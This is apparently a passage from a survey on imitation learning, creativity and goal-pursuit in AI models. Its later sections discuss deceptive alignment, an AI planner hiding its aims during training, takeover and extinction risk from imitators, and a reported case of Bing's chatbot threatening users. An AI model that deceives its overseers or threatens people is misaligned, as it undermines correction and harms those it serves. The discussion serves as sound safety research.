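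The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late stages, each pixel's estimate depended on an area less than about five pixels across, so a leg could form in one part of the picture regardless of how many were forming elsewhere. The trousers are original, but the process that made them so doesn't improve their quality.

Many image models also contain attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture. For one such model, the median match fell to 0.77, compared with only 0.48 for a formula for pure copying. The model often seemed to form a recognisable object out of the mosaic.

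Locality is only part of the explanation. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it, produced new and fairly realistic faces. With four shrinking steps, the network mostly copied its training photographs, and with two it produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of internal channels blurred the faces, even though each pixel's estimate still depended on the same area of the image.

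Levine and Weiss conclude that a network's new pictures look right only if its built-in tendencies suit the subject. They prove, for example, that a linear network learns only the average of the training pictures and how their pixels vary together. It would learn the same thing from any two collections that matched in these two respects, however different they looked.

The training pictures can also produce locality independently of the network's design, according to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026). The most accurate formula so far combines this effect with Kamb and Ganguli's constraints. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) points out that the training procedure matters too, because the design determines only which functions a network can represent, and training selects one of them.

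It is unclear how much of this applies to language. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to one kind of diffusion model for symbols such as words. For the kind that fills in masked words, locality and equivariance were not enough to explain how the model generalises. Most chatbots are not diffusion models, and their attention layers connect distant words.

### Measuring originality in artificial tasks

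It is hard to tell whether a language model's idea is original if the model has read most of the internet. Researchers disagree, for instance, about whether models' research ideas are new or reworded versions of existing ones. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using four artificial tasks in which a program can check every output. Two are modelled on combinational creativity and two on exploratory creativity.

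The first task, sibling discovery, is like making up a riddle such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it first, because it connects the shoes with the spies. In sibling discovery, a graph links each "parent" to its "children", and every training example names two children of the same parent and then the parent. The model is never given the graph, so it has to infer the links from the examples and then produce new combinations.

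Suppose parent X has the children a, b, c and d, and parent Y has e, f, g and h. Each parent has six possible pairs of children, so there are 12 correct combinations if we ignore the order of the siblings. Four training examples are enough to reveal every link:

$$(a,b,X),\quad (c,d,X),\quad (e,f,Y),\quad (g,h,Y)$$

That leaves eight correct combinations for the model to discover. The next table scores eight outputs that a model might produce.

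| Output | Counts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a, c, X | Yes | Correct and new |
| c, a, X | No | Repeats the first output |
| b, a, X | No | In the training data |
| g, h, Y | No | In the training data |
| e, h, Y | Yes | Correct and new |
| a, e, X | No | e is not a child of X |
| b, d, Y | No | b and d are children of X |
| f, g, Y | Yes | Correct and new |

Nagarajan and colleagues call the share of outputs that count the model's algorithmic creativity:

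$$\text{algorithmic creativity} = \frac{\mathrm{uniq}\left(\{s \in T : s \text{ is coherent and not in the training data}\}\right)}{|T|}$$

where *T* is the collection of outputs, |*T*| is its size, and uniq counts the different items in a set. The model in the example scores 3/8, or 37.5%. The measure combines quality, originality and diversity, so a model cannot get a high score by neglecting any of them.

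In the second task, triangle discovery, the model has to name three points that are all linked to one another. This is harder than finding one shared parent because the model must coordinate three links from memory. A third of its training examples are triangles and the rest are single links.

The other two tasks need no stored facts. In circle construction, the model writes a shuffled list of links that would form a ring if put in order. The list 3–7, 5–3, 7–5 qualifies, because 3 leads to 7, 7 to 5, and 5 back to 3. Line construction is the same, except that the links form a chain with two ends. A list with the same pattern as an earlier one but different numbers counts as a repeat.

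### Why predicting one token at a time favours repetition

Nagarajan and colleagues trained Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on each task in two ways. They used either next-token prediction alone or a combination of it and the teacherless training described earlier, in which the model has to predict the whole answer without seeing its beginning. The combination raised algorithmic creativity on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on sibling and triangle discovery, even though the researchers had chosen a learning rate that suited next-token prediction alone. Models trained with next-token prediction alone usually failed by repeating their training examples.

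The explanation resembles the one for the path-star task. A next-token model learns to predict the parent after seeing both siblings, which is easy because they share it. Once the model has learned this, predicting the parent no longer trains it to choose a parent in advance. It therefore has to learn which second siblings can follow each first one without using the parent that connects them.

Learning every ordered pair of siblings separately takes far more data than learning which children belong to each parent. The standard graph has five parents with 500 children each. A model that chose a parent and then two of its children would need to learn only 5 × 500 = 2,500 parent-child links. A model that learned each pair separately would need to learn 5 × 500 × 499, or about 1.25 million pairs. The 50,000 training examples include each link about 40 times on average but cover at most 4% of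 the pairs.

If this is right, putting the parent first should help next-token prediction, and on this task it did. But the next-token model still did much worse than a teacherless model that received the parent last, so token order explains only part of the gap. In the other three tasks, no part of the answer naturally comes before the rest, so reordering cannot help.

Nagarajan and colleagues ruled out another possible explanation, that teacherless training simply makes a model worse at memorising. They attached random strings of letters to the training examples. When they supplied a string from training, the teacherless model reproduced the matching example perfectly. It produced original answers only when the string was new.

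The comparison was less clear in small models. Teacherless training gave an 86-million-parameter transformer little or no benefit on some tasks, but a diffusion model of similar size scored up to five times as high as a model trained by next-token prediction. Small changes in format could also make a large difference. When the training examples described a triangle by its three corners instead of its three sides, all the small models did equally badly.

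Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap between the methods to shrink as the training data grow. They describe their result as evidence that next-token prediction uses data inefficiently, and contrast it with the near-total failure on the path-star task. Next-token models did produce some original answers, and both of the methods that did better also learn by imitation. The results therefore show a weakness in the usual training objective, but also that imitation can produce correct combinations that were absent from its training examples.

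The tasks also test a limited kind of originality. Every correct new answer has the same form as the training examples and comes from the same distribution, so a model never has to invent a new form, and transformational creativity is left out. Nagarajan and colleagues say the skills they measure are necessary for creativity but far from sufficient. In a first test on a realistic task, summarising news articles, teacherless training made the larger models' summaries only slightly more diverse, and on one of the two collections of articles the difference was not always noticeable.

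### Adding randomness before the first word

Low-temperature sampling helped imitators outperform the people they copied, but it also reduces variety, so a model asked ten times for a joke will tell the same one each time. A higher temperature adds variety by making each word less predictable, which can spoil a pun because several of its words have to fit together.

Nagarajan and colleagues tried adding the randomness earlier, in the input, a method they call seed-conditioning. They put a meaningless string, such as ten random capital letters, in front of each training example. To get a new answer, they give the trained model a new string. The model then produces varied answers even if it always outputs the most likely next token.

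Without these seeds, Gemma produced almost no original answers, even at higher temperatures, because it kept repeating the same one. Longer seeds helped more. The seeds made the answers more varied but did not reduce the number copied from the training data, whereas teacherless training did.

The method's success is surprising because the letters are unrelated to the examples that follow them. One conjecture is that the seed lets the model settle on a single idea at the start, whereas without a seed it has to calculate the probability of each next word across many possible ideas at once. Nagarajan and colleagues say that they don't fully understand the effect and that it may not carry over to realistic text. In the small transformer, seeds beat ordinary sampling on the two discovery tasks only when the program restricted each choice to the 50 most likely tokens. Seeds did not help the diffusion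 model.

### Children and language models choosing tools

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked children aged three to seven, adults and several language models how to do a job without the usual tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The teapot is right because one can trace around it, although people associate the ruler more closely with a compass. In a second test, they had to choose the object that goes best with the compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

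| | Picked the associated object | Picked the useful object |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

The models were better at finding the associated object than the useful one. The oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, found the useful object much less often than random guessing would, presumably because it chose by association. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

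Later models did much better on a harder version. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 new problems, so no model could have read the answers, and gave each two tempting wrong objects instead of one. When GPT-4o had to assess each object before choosing, it scored 85%, less than one percentage point below the 100 British adults tested. When it had to answer immediately, it scored at least 12 points below them.

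Gjerde and colleagues also question how Yiu and colleagues interpreted the original scores. GPT-4 scored about nine points below the children, but the children scored more than ten points below the adults, and nobody took that gap as evidence that children can't innovate.

Choosing an object from a short list may be too easy a test. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) also required ten models to identify which part of the object to use and which physical property made it suitable. A key can open a sealed box, for example, because its tip is rigid and sharp. The models often picked a plausible object, but their performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to get the part and property right. Increasing model size soon stopped improving performance, and unusual uses were especially difficult. Qian and colleagues used a language model to help build the reference answers,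 so some of the drop may come from workable answers missing from that set.

These studies provide little evidence about imitation alone, because most of the models were also trained on human preferences or other rewards. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. FLAN-T5 is the closest to imitation alone because its developers used only supervised training, but it is older and smaller than most of the other models.

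### How further training reduces variety

Comparing a base model with later versions of the same model is more informative. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) does this for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter sizes of Llama 3.1. The later versions were trained with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and, in most cases, preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer people choose when comparing two.

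When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model chose each number roughly equally often. The later versions strongly favoured 7, which people also tend to pick when they try to be random. The base model also chose 7 slightly more often than other numbers, so the bias probably began with imitation and grew worse with later training. In sequences of ten random numbers, the base model repeated numbers about as often as chance would, while the later versions usually avoided repeating any.

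West and Potts then had the models play two games in which a predictable player loses. The opponent was a program that could read the model's probabilities and choose the best reply to its most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the model chose among seven hiding places. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter model after each stage of the Tulu training recipe.

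| Stage reached | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Preference training | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which is still imitation, accounts for about a third of the total fall in the first game and just over half in the second. Preference training accounts for most of the rest. Imitating a narrow set of model answers can therefore make a model predictable before anyone adds a reward.

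In a test closer to art, West and Potts asked the base model and two fully trained versions for four-line poems on everyday subjects. Human judges compared the poems in pairs, with separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the winning poem in all four originality contests but never won for pleasantness. Its best poem about coffee included the line "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!", while a competing poem began "Rich aroma fills the air".

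This experiment is small, with only four subjects and five poems per model on each, but it suggests how the sameness arises. The judges' overall preferences rose with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but had almost no relation to originality (−0.08). If 60% of raters prefer a pleasant poem to a strange one, a model that copies what people write can still produce both kinds. Preference training raises the probability of the poem most raters prefer, so it can make the strange poem rare even though 40% of raters liked it better.

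*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) also compared base and further-trained versions of a model, using an earlier Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On open-ended requests, the base version's answers were 3.15 times as diverse, but the further-trained version scored 5.95 times as high for quality. Much of a base model's variety may therefore consist of poor answers, so variety alone does not show that base models are more creative.

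*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only valid outputs and found that further-trained models were more diverse in meaning than their base models. Suppose a base model gives 20 usable answers in 100, 18 of them different, and the later version gives 80, 40 of them different. The later version has a larger share of duplicates but more than twice as many different usable answers. Similarly, the study found that preference-trained models had more duplicates among their good answers than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but gave so many more good answers that they were still more diverse overall.

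These results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The later version may be better for someone who wants 40 usable ideas, while the base model may be better for someone who wants one very unusual poem and is willing to read many bad ones.

Preference training doesn't have to make outputs more alike. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two earlier methods that train for diversity, one by choosing more varied pairs for comparison and the other by changing the training objective. Both increased variety with little loss of quality. A chatbot's poems are therefore bland partly because of what its developers asked raters to judge and how they used the answers, so the blandness is weak evidence about what imitation alone can produce.

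### Whether recombination can produce a new concept

A more fundamental objection is that an imitator can only rearrange existing human ideas, and that rearranging old concepts never produces a new one. Kekulé's benzene ring seems to be a good example. If the rules allow only strings of carbon atoms, a chemist can combine strings forever without producing a ring.

Yiu and colleagues defend a version of this view, arguing that imitation interpolates, applying existing knowledge and skills to situations within the range of what is known, while innovation goes beyond that range. They accept that simple generalisation sometimes produces something new, as when a person who knows that a short ladder reaches one shelf infers that a taller one will reach a higher shelf. But they argue that striking innovations require either fresh exploration of the world or a causal model that can generate possibilities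 unlike anything observed before.

Critics reply that recombination can go deeper than this suggests. Gjerde and colleagues describe tool innovation as taking concepts apart and recombining the pieces. To replace a hammer, one breaks it down into properties such as weight, hardness and flatness, works out which matter, and finds those in a saucepan. These properties are familiar even though saucepans and hammers may rarely appear together in text.

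Geraint Wiggins made a related objection to Boden's third type, that transformation is just exploration at a higher level. It is a search among possible sets of rules instead of among the results that one set allows. Boden replied that the two differ because exploration leaves the original rules unchanged and transformation alters some of them. But Boden also accepted that a program can transform a style by applying fixed higher-level rules that change the lower-level ones.

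On this view, the benzene example is less decisive than it looks. Chemists in Kekulé's time knew about both rings and molecules, and the new idea joined the two. Whether that counts as recombination depends on the size of the pieces. Recombining whole theories produces little that is new, but every theory that anyone will ever write down is a recombination of letters. The claim that recombination cannot produce a new concept therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the pieces and the rules for joining them.

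Two of the defenders' points still hold after this reply. First, an innovator has to recognise which new combinations are good. Bad combinations, such as the three-legged trousers, far outnumber good ones, and an imitator can judge them only by what it has learned about good examples. Its judgement may be least reliable for the most unusual ideas. Second, as described earlier, no method of copying can supply information that the records lack, such as the result of an experiment when nothing in the records bears on it.

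Yiu and colleagues support their view with an experiment on causal discovery, but it does not isolate this second problem. Children as young as four played with a machine that lit up when they put certain blocks on it, and by experimenting they worked out which blocks mattered and whether the machine needed one block or two. Language models received written descriptions of what the children had tried and what had happened, but failed to work out the rule. The models had the same evidence as the children, so they failed at inference. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also struggled, which makes it harder to attribute the language models' failure to imitation.

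A more direct test would be to train a base model only on text written before a concept existed, and see whether it ever proposed the concept and used it correctly. A success would show that imitation alone can produce a transformation of the kind Boden described. The recent mathematical discoveries by AI systems don't show this, because those systems had also trained on rewards. A failure could reflect a shortage of data, since the text that survives from before Kekulé's proposal of 1865 is a tiny fraction of what today's models learn from.

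## Pursuing a goal by copying people who pursue goals

An agent trained only by imitation has no reward to pursue, but the people it imitates usually had goals. A chess player gives up a pawn to open a line, and a shopper walks past other shelves to reach the coffee. An agent that predicts such people's actions well can act as if it shared their goals.

### Working out which goal the person had

Recordings seldom state the goal, so the imitator has to infer it from the behaviour. Let *g* be one of the goals a person might have, π<sub>*g*</sub> the policy of someone with that goal, and *x* everything the imitator has seen so far. The best prediction of the next action is a weighted sum:

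$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_g P(g \mid x)\,\pi_g(a \mid x)$$

In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) write the cloned policy this way for an imitator that sees only the current state. Their sum can run over any hidden fact that shaped a recording, such as a goal, an instruction or the user's identity.

For example, an imitator might be trained on recordings of people filling an opaque jar from a huge pile of red and blue buttons. Half of the people are collecting red buttons and half blue, and everyone picks the colour they want 90% of the time. The imitator's first pick is red with probability ½. If it picks red and remembers doing so, the probability that it is copying a red collector rises to 0.9, and its next pick is red with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two reds, the odds that it is copying a red collector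 are 81 to 1 and its next pick is red with probability 0.89, so it has in effect settled on a goal. If the second pick is blue instead, the evidence cancels out and the third pick is red with probability ½ again.

An imitator with no memory sees only the pile, which looks the same to both groups, so it keeps picking red half the time and fills its jar with a mixture that nobody wanted. Over many jars, its share of red buttons matches the people's, so a developer who checked only the average would miss the failure. Ghugare and colleagues cite a general theorem that a memoryless clone of several demonstrators visits each state as often as they do on average, even though its individual runs may look like none of theirs.

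An imitator can sometimes infer the goal from the current state, without memory. Someone standing on a station platform, for example, is probably catching a train. An imitator wavers between goals when they call for different actions and nothing it can observe makes one more likely.

Here the imitator can treat its first pick as evidence of its goal without doing harm. In the two-door game described earlier, it deluded itself about where the prize was. A button collector's goal is a fact about the collector, and an imitator that keeps collecting the colour it picked first produces the same mixture of jars as the people did. The imitator would delude itself again if people had chosen their colour because of something they knew, for instance that the blue buttons were cracked.

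An imitator can pursue a goal more consistently than the people it copies. If it always takes the more likely colour after the first pick, it fills a jar of ten with one colour, while the people average nine of one colour. A written request such as "collect the red ones" can settle which colour it favours before the first pick, provided the recordings include people responding to such requests.

### Asking for a better outcome

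Developers can train an imitator to take a requested outcome as input. During training, they label each recorded run with its outcome and give the imitator that label, so it learns what people did in runs that ended that way. Afterwards, a user supplies the label for the outcome they want. *RvS* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of label: a state the run later reached and the reward it collected. Training with the first kind is still imitation alone, because nothing scores the outcome. The second kind adds a reward signal, although the training step is the same supervised prediction.

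Reward labels have had the more thorough analysis. The total reward of a run is called its return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show what a perfect learner with unlimited data does when someone requests a return *G*:

$$\pi(a \mid s, G) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(G \mid s, a)}{P(G \mid s)}$$

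Here β is the demonstrators' policy. Requesting *G* multiplies β's probability for each action by how often *G* followed that action in that state, divided by how often *G* followed the state overall. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the formula also works for a request for several scores at once.

Asking an imitator for a win makes it favor moves that win more often, but it still partly follows the demonstrators' habits. Suppose that in some chess position people attack 20% of the time and win 60% of those games, and defend 80% of the time and win 30%. They win 36% overall. When asked for a win, the imitator attacks with probability 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.36, or one third. If the rest of the game goes as before, it wins 40% of the time, though always attacking would win 60%. If it instead chose the most likely move, it would always defend and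 win only 30%.

Luck causes a different problem. Suppose one action always pays 99 cents, another pays a dollar 1% of the time and nothing otherwise, and the demonstrators choose each equally often. Every recorded run that earned a dollar used the gamble, so an imitator that is asked for a dollar gambles every time and earns an average of one cent. Asking for 99 cents instead would make it choose the safe action.

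In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, no requested outcome makes an imitator reliably choose the better action. One action wins 99% of the time, but people choose it only 1% of the time. They otherwise choose an action that wins 1% of the time. Each action therefore produces half of the recorded wins, so an imitator asked to win picks the better action only half the time. It still wins about half the time, while the people it copies win about 2% of the time.

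The main theorem limits how far an imitator with unlimited data can fall short of the request:

$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return obtained} \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{c}+2\right)H^2$$

In this bound, ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently than expected, and *c* is the smallest share of runs from any starting state that achieved the requested return. The theorem also assumes that the requested return goes down by the reward the agent has already collected. In a fully predictable world, ε is zero, and the imitator achieves the requested return as long as some recorded runs did.

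Such runs can be extremely rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a predictable task with only four states in which any request that improves on the demonstrators' behaviour needs about 10<sup>*H*/2</sup> recordings, where *H* is the number of steps. A 20-step task would need about ten billion. The demonstrators often make each of the right choices, but they almost never make all of them in one run, and the method learns from whole runs.

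The researchers tested this with a simulated point that wandered at random across a plane. When the reward rose gradually towards a target, imitators given a requested total reward did well. When a larger ring of negative reward surrounded the target, almost no recorded run had a positive total, and the imitators never achieved one. On a standard task of manipulating a pen with a simulated hand, the imitators beat a typical method of reinforcement learning from recordings when both had only 25 human demonstrations. The reinforcement learning method did better with 5,000 demonstrations from a skilled policy.

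### Routes that nobody showed

Suppose half the recorded travellers go from the airport through the central station to the museum, and the other half go from a hotel through the same station to the stadium. A person at the airport who wants to see a match can combine the first half of one trip with the second half of the other, which researchers call trajectory stitching. An imitator trained on these recordings to reach requested goals has never seen the airport and the stadium in the same trip, so its training doesn't determine what it will do at the airport when asked to reach the stadium.

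Ghugare and colleagues used a five-state example to prove that unlimited recordings from the same travellers would not supply the missing pair. An imitator with no memory and no request would sometimes make the trip by chance, because at the station it would follow the stadium crowd half the time.

The recordings contain the information needed to plan the trip. Dynamic programming, the technique behind many reinforcement learning methods, uses this information to calculate each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The stadium's value passes back to the station and then to the airport, even though the two steps come from different recordings. The limit therefore comes from learning to predict actions from outcomes within single runs.

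Some researchers had reported that outcome-conditioned imitators could stitch. Ghugare and colleagues examined the mazes used in those reports and found that most of the test pairs of start and goal already appeared together in the recordings. They built new mazes in which none of the test pairs appeared together. Two well-known imitators struggled there: a simple network that sees the current state and the request, and the Decision Transformer, which also sees the history of the run. Neither ten times as much data nor extra layers helped the Decision Transformer much.

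Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments suggest why a longer memory can stop an agent from reaching its goal. In their first test, some runs went from the starting area to the top of the map, passing a point from which other runs went to the goal. The simple network followed the usual route up to that point and then turned towards the goal. The Decision Transformer always carried on to the top, because every run from its starting area had done so. Its memory kept it on that route, just as memory keeps the button collector to one colour.

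When the researchers added runs that went in the wrong direction from the start, the simple network failed too. It had succeeded earlier by following the most common route, and the request had little effect until the agent was already on the way to the goal.

Ghugare and colleagues' remedy changes only the goals used as labels, so the program still learns by imitation alone. Suppose a traveller left the airport by a certain road and reached the station. The program finds another recording that passes close to the station, picks a later point on it, such as the stadium, and labels the traveller's choice of road with that point as an additional goal. This improved both imitators on five of six mazes. It also helped the simple network on all four tasks with images, including one where each demonstrator had collected only one of two keys and the test required both.

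The remedy needs a way to tell which states are close together, and two photographs can look alike even when the places are far apart. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such methods struggle when states are images or one agent must handle many tasks. Picking new goals at random doesn't solve this, because most of them can't be reached from the state they are paired with. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) warns that training on such pairs can make the agent worse.

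Newer methods estimate which connections would work. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) adds an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal and has the agent maximise that estimate. *QHyer* (2026) also conditions on an estimated value. In one maze that the paper uses as an illustration, the Decision Transformer never reached the goal, while *QHyer*'s agent and one based on dynamic programming did.

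*NEEDLEWORK* (2026) edits robot recordings before training. One network proposes actions that might lead from a moment in one recording to a moment in another, and a second network predicts whether those actions would reach it and in how many steps. Joining recordings with the actions that pass this check can cut out detours and keep useful parts of failed attempts.

These methods learn from recordings, but they choose among actions or connections by predicting consequences, so their success doesn't show that copying alone is enough. It is also unsettled how much they need beyond copying. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) questions the common view that stitching depends on the step-by-step value updates used in reinforcement learning.

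### Adding a planner to an imitator

A system can also leave the choice of actions to a separate planner and use the imitator only to judge how human a plan looks. Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, trained a network on recordings of skilled driving in a simulator. Given the surroundings, it assigns a probability density *q* to any path the car might take over the next four seconds. The planner then searches for the path *s* that maximises

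$$\log q(s \mid \phi) + \log p(\mathcal{G} \mid s, \phi)$$

where φ is what the car observes and the second term measures how well the path meets a goal 𝒢 that the user supplies after training.

Suppose the goal lies round a corner to the left, and the planner multiplies each path's score for resembling the demonstrators' driving by its score for meeting the goal. Driving straight on scores 0.7 and 0.001, for a product of 0.0007. A proper left turn scores 0.05 and 0.9, for a product of 0.045. Cutting across the pavement scores 0.00001 and 0.99, for a product of about 0.00001. The planner picks the proper turn because it has the highest product. The demonstrators never drove on the pavement, so the planner needs no rule against it.

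Earlier driving systems trained by imitation accepted a few commands, such as "turn left", that had to appear as labels in the training data. Rhinehart and colleagues could give their system a point, a region or a map of potholes that no demonstrator had encountered. When the goal was on the wrong side of the road, the car still drove towards it on the correct side. The system outperformed six imitation methods and one planning-based method.

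The network in this system learned by imitation alone, but the search is what let the system pursue new goals. An ordinary route planner also supplied the sequence of points to drive to, so the learned part only had to handle the next few seconds of driving.

### Whether an imitator would have goals of its own

Nobody disputes that imitators can behave as though they had goals. People disagree about what happens inside a very capable imitator, and about whether it might pursue goals that the humans it copied never had.

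According to one argument, imitating a person who pursues goals can require planning. If a driver's usual road is closed and no recording covers the streets of the detour, an imitator has to predict the driver's route by working out which streets lead to the destination. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate a person's reasoning about means and ends must contain the ability to reason that way.

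A successful predictor would have to compute this, but a trained network may not manage to. The maze experiments posed much the same problem as the closed road, and the networks mostly failed. Even a successful imitator would plan as the driver would, so if the driver would give up after half an hour, an accurate copy would too. Making the imitator more capable would make it match the driver more closely, including in when it gives up.

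Random outputs almost never accomplish anything difficult, so a skilful action needs an explanation. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes gives two that work in practice: the system searched for actions that would bring about some result, or it learned what skilled people do and did the same. Byrnes argues that the first kind of system will by default use any means that works, including deception, whereas the second won't, because most people don't behave like that.

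In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes 99% of the competence of current language models to imitation and illustrates this with invented numbers. A model's chance of correctly proving a hard theorem might be 10<sup>−50</sup> before any training, 0.1% after next-token prediction, 1% after training on preferences and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. In this example, the probability rises by roughly 49.5 factors of ten, and 47 of them come from next-token prediction, the imitation stage.

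That way of counting favours imitation. Many of the 47 factors are needed just to produce grammatical sentences and valid notation, while the last 2.5 turn a model that almost always fails into a useful one. Byrnes also accepts that the rule may stop holding as developers do more reinforcement learning.

A commenter on the 2026 essay raised the more basic objection that people invent things by pursuing consequences, so a good enough imitator of people would invent things too. On this view, a system that can't invent things is a poor imitator, and its failure is weak evidence about imitation in general. Byrnes replied with the narrower claim that language models copy what people know at a given time much better than they copy how people learn. If that is right, the two sources of competence are separate in today's networks but need not be in an ideal imitator.

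Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even very advanced imitators would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they had it. An imitator that gained such control and allowed extinction would be easy to tell apart from any human, so it would be failing at imitation, which is what its training improves.

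Most of their paper answers arguments that some part of the imitator might take over the whole. They reply to Yudkowsky that a planning routine must be given a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do. A routine that predicts how a person would build a computer business produces a plan for that person. The plan affects the imitator's outputs only where the person would have acted on it.

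David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve X in the best possible way" is a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would", so a learner biased toward simple rules might adopt it. Cohen and Hutter answer that the rule has to fit all the recordings of human behaviour. People don't seize the world's resources to make sure they finish a task, and a rule that switches from human to optimal behaviour in a few special contexts is more complicated than one that doesn't.

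The best-known worry is deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A network might contain a planner with its own aims that behaves well during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues those aims later. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a network must also contain a part that works out what a human would do, or it could not imitate well. During training, the planner only ever approves that part's answer. A constant could replace it, so training should gradually put the planner's weights to better use.

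They concede that this reply is not conclusive, since it depends on the network's design. It becomes more complicated if the planner and the predictor share weights.

Cohen and Hutter's main argument also relies on the imitation being good in situations unlike the recordings. Byrnes points out that language models don't always generalise as people do, citing the threats made by an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and that much of their training text is fiction or raw data. Cohen and Hutter address fiction by arguing that a human author can describe a machine taking over a fictional world but can't write a plan that would work in the real one, so a model imitating the author couldn't either. This argument doesn't settle what an imitator would do in circumstances its recordings don't cover.

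### How often an imitator does what its demonstrator never would

A low training loss doesn't rule out behaviour that the demonstrator would never show. Suppose the demonstrator never presses a certain button, but the imitator presses it with probability 0.001 at each step. This raises the average loss per step by about 0.001, which a developer would hardly notice. Over 1,000 steps, the imitator has a 63% chance of pressing the button at least once.

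The imitation loss measures divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator. It is large if the imitator rarely does what the demonstrator does, but it can be tiny even if the imitator sometimes does things the demonstrator never does. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that in new situations even an ideal imitator may do things the demonstrator never would.

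Their imitator is the weighted mixture of programs described at the start, in which shorter programs count for more. Every program that might describe the demonstrator has a longer counterpart that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then switches to a different policy. If describing the event and the new policy takes *k* extra bits, the longer program starts with at least 2<sup>−*k*</sup> times the weight of the original. Both programs fit recordings made before the event equally well, so those recordings can't change the ratio. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives the new policy a share of at least 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.

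With *k* at 20, the share is about one in a million, and a realistic description would take far more bits. An imitator that only samples from its mixture would therefore almost never switch. Cohen and colleagues see the danger in adding a reward. Developers often train a model on rewards while penalising it for moving away from an imitator. The total penalty for adopting the new policy completely is only about *k* bits, however long the agent's lifetime. More recordings help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

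An imitator that can ask for help avoids this problem in theory. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe one that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.7 to braking and 0.3 to steering, and another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, steers with probability 0.3 and, with the remaining probability of 0.1, asks the demonstrator to choose.

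If the true model is in the set and gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own. A parameter α determines how unlikely a model must become before the imitator drops it. If the true model starts with weight *w*, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/*w*. The probability that the imitator asks for help falls towards zero over time.

The central theorem concerns any event *B*, such as a disaster, that would have probability *p* over *t* steps if the demonstrator acted throughout. The probability that *B* happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the set is at most

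$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\ln\ln\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where |*A*| is the number of possible actions. As *p* shrinks towards zero, so does the bound, but only about as fast as one over the cube of the logarithm of 1/*p*.

In practice, this makes the guarantee too weak to provide a usable safety margin. With two actions, 100 steps, a starting weight of ½ on the true model and an α of 0.1, the bound falls below 1, and so begins to rule anything out, only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event is below about one in 10<sup>461</sup>. The theorem does show that a guarantee of this kind is possible without assuming, as earlier theory did, that the agent can restart after a disaster.

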